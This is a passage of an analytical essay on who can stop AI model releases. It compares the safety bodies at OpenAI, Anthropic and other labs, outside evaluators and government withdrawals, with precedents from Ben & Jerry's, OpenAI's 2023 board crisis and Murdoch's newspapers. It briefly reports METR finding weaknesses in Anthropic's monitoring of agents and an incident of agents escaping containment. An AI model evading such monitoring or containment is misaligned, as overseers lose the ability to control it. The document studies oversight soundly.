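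The other members OpenAI named in 2024 were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The committee still had four members in November 2025. All but Kolter have also served on the company's board. The mission-only rule bars them from considering shareholders' profit when they judge safety, but they spend much of their time at OpenAI overseeing the business whose launches they may have to stop.

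The committee may also lack the means to judge a release's safety independently. Its members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the charity employs anyone to help them oversee the company. OpenAI's executives brief them on the safety tests for major releases. If the briefing omits a danger, the committee will probably miss it. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in 2026 that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the charity a "grantmaking organization".

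The charity has a contract that gives the committee a right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders can't tell whether each major release needs the committee's consent or goes ahead unless the committee objects. If releases go ahead by default, a busy part-time committee could let a model through by doing nothing. Not For Private Gain has also asked OpenAI to confirm that the contract will stay in force if the company sells shares to the public.

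OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has a weaker legal footing. Its role appears in the voluntary Preparedness Framework. In May 2026 OpenAI published a narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European law. According to Not For Private Gain, this document does not give the group the same responsibility for judging dangers and safeguards. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the Frontier Governance Framework, but if executives bypassed the advisory group, they might break only a voluntary promise.

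In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* added one review before staff use a model and another before its release. The first review extends checks to internal use, where the attack on Hugging Face had exposed a gap. The company also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough.

OpenAI also says a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That would let OpenAI act quickly on a decision to stop. But a reviewer has the power to stop a release only if the executive who wants to proceed can't overrule the reviewer or assign the review to someone more agreeable.

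### Whether OpenAI's committee has used its power

Kolter testified in May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had delayed other models by asking for more data before its final review. He said nobody had resisted. His testimony is the best public evidence that a body outside management has held back a leading AI company's models.

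Outsiders lack most of the information they would need to judge OpenAI's committee. Not For Private Gain notes that the public does not know when or why the committee used its power. A two-day delay to finish some paperwork would be very different from a ninety-day delay that cost $2 billion. Executives may not have resisted because they respect the committee, or because it has asked only for delays they could easily accept. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what would happen if Altman refused to delay a release.

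OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that September, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI's own researchers raised the safety concerns, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The episode shows that OpenAI's managers will sometimes delay a release, but it is not clear whether the committee took part, so it offers little evidence about who can force them to.

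OpenAI said that the committee would oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier failures to contain the models.

### The panel that would have verified AGI

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. The companies wanted the panel because large sums depended on whether such a claim was true. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed the claim, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods would last until then or until 2030, whichever came first. If OpenAI could declare AGI by itself, it could end those obligations whenever it liked.

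The panel would have had no say over releases. OpenAI could have sold a model whether or not the panel called it AGI. In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft removed the panel's main job. Under their revised agreement, OpenAI's payments run until 2030 regardless of its technological progress, and Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models until 2032. The companies' summary of the new terms does not mention the panel, and they had not announced any members.

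The change came as the definition of AGI was about to matter more. Not For Private Gain cites a 2026 interview in which Altman predicted that OpenAI would have AGI, by his own definition, running internally before 2027. If OpenAI claims to have reached AGI, outsiders will have to judge that claim without the panel.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The other four developers published or revised their own safety frameworks in 2025. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has internal councils approve a response when a model reaches a warning threshold. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* leaves the final decision to executive officers or their delegates. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* commits the company not to release a model that it classes as high-risk until it has reduced the danger, but the company's leaders make that judgment. xAI's *Risk Management Framework*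 provides for "risk owners", staff responsible for particular dangers.

| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who else can stop a release | Who can replace the decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Red Team; the trust | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board; the trust in one case | The board, most of which the trust elects |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The charity's safety committee; the company's board | The company's board, which the charity appoints |
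| Google DeepMind | Internal safety staff | Executives and internal councils | Alphabet's management and board | Alphabet's board; its two founders hold just over half the votes |
| Microsoft | Internal reviewers | Executive officers or delegates | The board | The board, which ordinary shareholders elect |
| Meta | Internal reviewers | Company leaders | The board | The board; Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes |
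| xAI | Risk owners | Company leaders | SpaceX's management and board | SpaceX's board; Elon Musk holds most of the votes |

At Meta and SpaceX, the chief executive also controls the election of the directors who are supposed to supervise him, so a director who voted against a release could lose their seat. This control can favour caution as well as speed, but it makes the model's safety depend on what one person wants. Zuckerberg could accept the $1.3 billion loss in the delay case without fearing that other shareholders would replace him, whereas Microsoft's chief executive lacks that protection.

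Microsoft and OpenAI once jointly ran a Deployment Safety Board, which was closer to split authority. But the board could not physically prevent Microsoft from testing GPT-4 in India without approval, because Microsoft already had a working copy of the model.

### What outside evaluators can do

In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. (A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend.) METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

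METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

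METR's access was valuable because someone reading only the public report would have missed that last point. But METR could only publish its opinion, and its review appeared about three months after the date Anthropic's claim applied to. In the delay case, a review that slow would arrive as the ninety days ended, and the model would have been on sale throughout.

Evaluators who work inside a company can find problems sooner. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its researchers had spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several weaknesses. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour and published their findings in August.

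Anthropic and OpenAI gained useful criticism from these arrangements and kept control of their releases. Both sides have reason to stay on good terms, because an evaluator who is too harsh may lose access to the next model, and a company that turns away a respected evaluator will look as though it is hiding something. An embedded evaluator would become a keyholder only if the company also needed that person's consent to proceed, as in Rosenbacke and colleagues' proposal for independent teams inside laboratories.

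### Government orders to withdraw a model

The US government has used a stronger power over releases than any evaluator has. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their launch. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

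An executive order issued that month had called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 article in Lawfare, argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. A company that has seen a rival lose its best product for nineteen days has good reason to ask for the government's approval, even if the order does not require it.

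The threat would still not have changed the outcome of the delay case. At the same cost per day as the ninety-day wait, a nineteen-day withdrawal would cost the company about $0.4 billion. Shareholders gain $1.3 billion by releasing early, so they would still profit even if they knew the withdrawal was coming. Unlike the testing, a short withdrawal after launch might also do nothing to reduce the danger.

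The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. A company therefore can't easily learn in advance what evidence would satisfy the government, and the public can't tell whether officials stopped a model because it was dangerous or because its maker had displeased them.

Since August 2026, Article 93 of the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Developers do not need the Commission's consent before they release a model, but the Commission can act when it finds a serious risk, without waiting for victims to win a lawsuit.

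### Which arrangements count as split authority

Anthropic's rule for releases that rely on comparison with rivals comes closest to split authority. Management can't satisfy the rule without the trust's approval, and neither management nor investors can ordinarily dismiss the trustees. The board's separate approval adds less of a check, because the trust can replace most of the directors. For other releases, the trust can intervene by replacing directors, but this may happen too late to stop the release.

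OpenAI's committee has a broader stop power, since it can halt a release whatever reason the chief executive gives. Authority is formally split, because a release requires the agreement of both the committee and the chief executive, but the two are not fully independent. The charity's board supplies the committee's members and appoints the company's directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. The two boards have mostly the same members, including Altman.

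In the delay case, OpenAI's rules would let the committee impose the ninety days of testing if it learned of the danger in time. Anthropic's trust could insist on the testing only if management relied on what rivals were doing. At the other four companies, the chief executive could release the model immediately unless the company's own directors intervened.

OpenAI could make its committee more independent without changing the committee's legal powers. It could appoint a majority who sit only on the charity's board, give them their own technical staff, and publish the contract that sets out what they must approve. Anthropic would have to go further and extend the trust's right of approval to every release above a stated level of danger.

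## What happened when boards protecting a mission overruled investors

Investors did not choose the independent board of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's or the board that ran OpenAI until November 2023, and both boards could put a mission ahead of profit. Each made a decision that investors opposed, lost the open fight that followed, and then lost most or all of its members.

### The bargain at Ben & Jerry's

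Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and used it to campaign politically as well as to sell ice cream. In 2000 they sold it to the consumer-goods company Unilever for $326 million, on condition that an independent board would protect its social mission, according to Birchall (2026) in *‘They ain’t got no soul’*.

According to Fried and Reiter, the contracts put Unilever in charge of money and operations and let it appoint the chief executive and two of the board's eleven directors. The other nine directors chose their own successors, and Unilever could not remove them. The board was responsible for the company's "historical social mission" and its charitable giving. It could also stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in a way that a majority reasonably thought inconsistent with the "essential integrity" of the brand.

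The board had real power to block uses of the trademark, even though Unilever wholly owned the company. But a licence to make ice cream abroad is both a use of the brand and a business operation, so the board and Unilever could each claim authority over it.

For twenty years, Unilever and the board of Ben & Jerry's settled their disagreements in private. The board backed flavours that supported Barack Obama's presidency and action on climate change. By the board's account, Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory in 2008 after the directors objected. The directors sometimes considered suing Unilever but did not.

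### Sales in Israel and the occupied territories

Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel under licence since the late 1980s and also sold it in the territories Israel has occupied since 1967. In about 2014, activists began pressing the board to end those sales. In May 2021 the board decided that selling in the West Bank was inconsistent with the brand's integrity. On 19 July the company announced it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

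The announcement added that the ice cream would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive had inserted that sentence against the board's wishes, and the board told NBC News that the statement did not reflect its position. It was unclear what the arrangement could be, because Israeli law forbids companies from selling in one area while refusing to sell in another.

Israeli and American politicians condemned the decision. At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities, and Zinger sued. Because the board had power over licences, Unilever settled in June 2022 by selling Zinger the business instead of licensing it. The sale permanently gave Zinger the rights needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names.

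The board sued in July, arguing that the founders had insisted on explicit protection for the brand, as Fortune (2022) reported. A federal judge refused to block the transfer because the board had not shown irreparable harm. The two sides settled that December. Under the settlement, as later amended, Unilever promised $5 million for human-rights and humanitarian groups and at least $2 million a year for ten years to support Palestinian almond farmers, or $25 million in all.

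### How the independent directors lost their seats

The settlement soon broke down. The board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, could choose the groups that would receive the $5 million, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. Unilever rejected her first choices, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. The directors sued again that November. They accused Unilever of withholding payments and blocking statements about Gaza, and later of suppressing criticism of President Trump. Unilever denied censoring them.

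In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice-cream business as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. It kept a 19.9% stake, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. Ben & Jerry's then adopted a nine-year limit on directors' service, counting years already served, and presented it as a way to secure the social mission for the long term. The limit forced out Mittal and two other directors. Three more refused to sign Magnum's code of conduct, which Magnum says made them ineligible. By late January 2026, six of the eight directors had gone, and the remaining two had links to Magnum and Unilever, as Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported. Mittal is suing for defamation over the circumstances of the departure.

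The owner also controlled the company's money. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity that had received about $5 million a year from the company, lost that funding in 2025 and announced in July 2026 that it would close by the end of the year. Wells-Spackman reports that the companies cite an unpublished audit they say found mismanagement and conflicts of interest, and that Cohen denies these allegations.

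On 21 August 2026, federal judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the directors' ten claims and part of an eighth, according to Stempel's *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*. Castel wrote that the contracts listed all of the board's powers, and that "they do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's" (quoted in DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026)). The former directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue over the missed payments.

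Five days later the company named three new independent directors, all with backgrounds in civil rights, social policy or the environment, ESG Dive reported. Cohen told Wells-Spackman that they seemed like "really good people" but that the company had appointed them illegally. In October the founders were still trying to separate the brand from Magnum (Neerman, 2026, *Long summer boosts sales at Magnum*).

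### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's board had far more power in 2023 than the board of Ben & Jerry's ever did. Its six directors ran a charity that fully controlled the commercial company, including its money and staff. Microsoft had committed up to $13 billion but had no seat on the board. OpenAI had advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Greg Brockman, who had chaired the board, resigned from the company the same day. The board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

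OpenAI's senior managers demanded an explanation. One of them, Jason Kwon, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. A director answered that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. That was a defensible reading of the board's duty to a charity whose purpose was safe AI, but it was unlikely to persuade employees who stood to lose their jobs and the value of their shares.

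On Sunday the board refused to take Altman back, and Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. By Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Sutskever signed it, and so did Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive on Friday and replaced on Sunday. The directors still had all their legal powers, but OpenAI would have lost nearly all its staff if the signatories had left. On 22 November the directors agreed to bring Altman back. All of them except D'Angelo left the board, and Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer.

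### Why the board fired Altman

Emmett Shear, who replaced Murati as interim chief executive, said within days that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Many people had assumed at first that the directors acted to stop a dangerous product.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. After interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents, the firm concluded that the previous directors dismissed Altman after losing trust in him, and not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that they had the authority to dismiss him, but that his conduct did not require it. It also found that they acted hastily, without a full inquiry, a warning to important stakeholders or a chance for Altman to respond,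 and that they did not expect to destabilise the company.

OpenAI did not publish the full report, and the client was the board that had replaced most of the people under investigation. Toner gave a different emphasis in May 2024, saying the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about safety procedures. McCauley testified to similar doubts at the Musk trial. The accounts are partly compatible, because a part-time board depends on the chief executive to tell it whether a model is safe and can lose confidence in that person without objecting to any particular model. If that happened here, the case is mainly about a board that could not trust its information, and it is little evidence of what would happen to a board that openly delayed a release for safety.

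### The charge that such boards do too much

Fried and Reiter use these two cases to warn that directors who choose their own successors, and so cannot be replaced by investors, may cause "double trouble" by harming investors and also setting back their own mission. At Ben & Jerry's, Zinger held a licence that was about to expire and ended up owning the business permanently. At OpenAI, Altman stayed, while most of the directors left at once and Sutskever and Murati later left to found competing companies. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors who answered to people with money at stake would have caused either crisis. They recommend letting a large majority of investors remove such directors, as Anthropic's original trust terms did.

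The evidence that investors suffered is mixed. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the 2021 announcement, but Fried and Reiter acknowledge that it had also just published disappointing results. The headline of the article they cite attributes the fall to rising commodity prices. New York's pension fund sold $111 million of Unilever's shares, which was less than 0.1% of the company's value. Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, announced his retirement in 2022, but only after a failed bid for another business and the arrival of an activist investor. The lawsuits and bad publicity did harm the company, though nobody has measured their effects separately.

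OpenAI's investors faced a much greater risk, because the company would have been worth little without its staff. In the end they suffered no lasting losses, and the employees' planned share sale went ahead.

Whether the boards damaged their missions depends on what would have happened if they had done nothing. Zinger would probably have kept a licence and kept selling in the same places. The directors' fight made those sales permanent, but it ended the company's profits from them and produced the promise of $25 million. At OpenAI, Sutskever and Murati might have left anyway, and Sutskever's new company, Safe Superintelligence, might serve a mission owed to humanity just as well as OpenAI would have.

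Two failures are also too few to estimate the rate of such crises precisely. The arrangement at Ben & Jerry's lasted 21 years before its public crisis and OpenAI's lasted under five, an average of one crisis for every thirteen years of operation. If such crises occur at a constant rate, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from one every five years to one a century.

Fried discloses a past role as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration related to one of these disputes. That is a reason to check the paper's reading of the contracts, though it does not make the argument wrong. Fried and Reiter contend that the decision on Israel fell outside the historical mission, which they say dealt with matters such as sustainability, charity and growth hormones in milk. They also contend that the decision was not "nonpartisan", as the company's articles required. Yet the passage they quote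 from the articles also mentions eliminating injustices in "international communities". In any case, the board's power over trademark licences depended on the brand's integrity as well as on a list of social priorities.

The claim that only Ben & Jerry's had tried such an arrangement before depends on a narrow definition. The news agency Reuters went public in 1984 and, to protect its independence, gave a trustee-run company a special share that could outvote all the others. No comparable crisis followed. But in 2008 the trustees waived a 15% limit on ownership so that the Thomson family could take control, which a critic could call a concession.

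### The older worry that they do too little

Most critics of boards that protect a mission expect them to give in to financial pressure, in line with the amoral drift argument. Two of Rupert Murdoch's newspaper purchases support that view.

In 1981 the British government let Murdoch buy *The Times* and *The Sunday Times* without a competition inquiry. In return, Murdoch promised that a group of independent directors would have to approve the appointment or dismissal of either paper's editor. A year later Murdoch demanded that Harold Evans, the editor of *The Times*, resign. Evans held out for several days and then resigned, so the directors never voted on a dismissal. Evans later wrote that Murdoch had broken the promises.

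Murdoch made a similar promise to win over the family that controlled *The Wall Street Journal* in 2007. A committee of five outsiders would have to approve any change in the paper's top editors. Its managing editor, Marcus Brauchli, resigned under pressure four months after the sale closed. The committee complained that it had learned of the resignation too late, but it accepted the resignation and approved Murdoch's choice of successor.

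The directors in London did once refuse to confirm an editor. In January 2013 they rejected John Witherow's appointment at *The Times* because they feared that the company meant to merge the two papers. He ran the paper as "acting editor" until they approved him that September.

These directors could block the dismissal or appointment of an editor, but the owner got the same result through a resignation and an acting editor, neither of which needed their approval. Unilever did much the same when it sold its Israeli business instead of renewing a licence. An AI company could do this by pressing its head of safety to resign, if outsiders could veto only a dismissal.

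The two criticisms can be reconciled. The newspapers' directors mostly avoided a fight, while those at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI started one and lost. In all these cases, the owner or the staff did not need the directors' cooperation. Making directors answer to investors, as Fried and Reiter prefer, would prevent some reckless fights but would not help directors win a justified one.

### When mission and profit mostly agree

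Charitable owners can control large companies for decades without this kind of conflict. A trust that supports a school for poor children holds about 80% of the votes at the chocolate maker Hershey, and a foundation that funds medical research and other good causes controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. Fried and Reiter argue that neither example should reassure OpenAI's investors. The trust and the foundation need company dividends to fund their work, so they usually want what other shareholders want, while OpenAI's charity may have to stop a profitable product because it is dangerous.

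Fights can occur even when a charity and the other investors in its company agree about profit. In 2002 Hershey's trustees tried to sell the company to diversify the school trust's investments, and the share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who supervised the charity and was running for governor, went to court to protect the town of Hershey, and the trustees gave up. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff (2008) estimated that blocking the sale cost shareholders $2.7 billion. California's and Delaware's attorneys general have a similar role at OpenAI, so political pressure could reach its charity in the same way.

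Novo Nordisk's foundation won a confrontation with the company's independent directors in 2025. The company had lost ground in the market for weight-loss drugs, and the foundation wanted faster change than the directors did. The chair and six other directors left, and the foundation's chair took over. The foundation held about three-quarters of the votes and had its own wealth. It also wanted the company to sell more drugs, so employees with shares had little reason to resist.

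### What decided the outcomes

Control of money mattered most at Ben & Jerry's. The board was supposed to direct the company's charitable giving, but the owner could stop paying. A keyholder at an AI company would be safer with an endowment, or with several years' funding in escrow. The keyholder would also need an express right to sue in its own name, because a court may not infer one from its other powers.

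OpenAI's directors controlled the money but did not have the staff's loyalty. Microsoft's offer made this decisive because it gave employees somewhere to go together. The directors might have kept some support if they had explained themselves. They gave no examples, and so asked 770 people to trust four directors over a chief executive whom most of them knew better. A board that expects a fight should therefore collect evidence from people other than the chief executive, and in a form it can publish. Confidentiality and the risk of a lawsuit may limit what it can say, which is a reason to put its concerns in writing before a crisis.

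The scope of the board's power caused less dispute at OpenAI, where nobody seriously doubted that the board could dismiss Altman. At Ben & Jerry's, the parties spent years arguing over whether sales in the West Bank were a question of brand, mission or operations. A power to halt any release above a measured level of danger leaves less to argue about than a duty to preserve a company's values. But a narrow power is easier to evade, so the rule has to cover other ways to get the same result, such as selling the model or making a series of small updates.

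OpenAI's directors also chose the most disruptive power they had. If the board in the delay case refuses to release the model for ninety days, it costs shareholders $1.3 billion. If it fires the chief executive and this creates even a 2% chance that the $100 billion company collapses, shareholders lose an expected $2 billion from that risk alone. An employee with $10 million in shares loses $130,000 from the delay but could lose the whole $10 million in a collapse. Employees who would threaten to leave over a dismissal might therefore tolerate a delay. This fits OpenAI's later experience, since Zico Kolter testified that nobody resisted when the safety committee asked for delays.

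OpenAI's directors said they could not rely on what Altman told them, and a power to delay releases would not have solved that problem. A chief executive who misleads a board can also mislead it about whether a model is ready, or ignore its refusal to approve a release. Somebody must still be able to dismiss the chief executive, and must have a successor whom the staff will accept.
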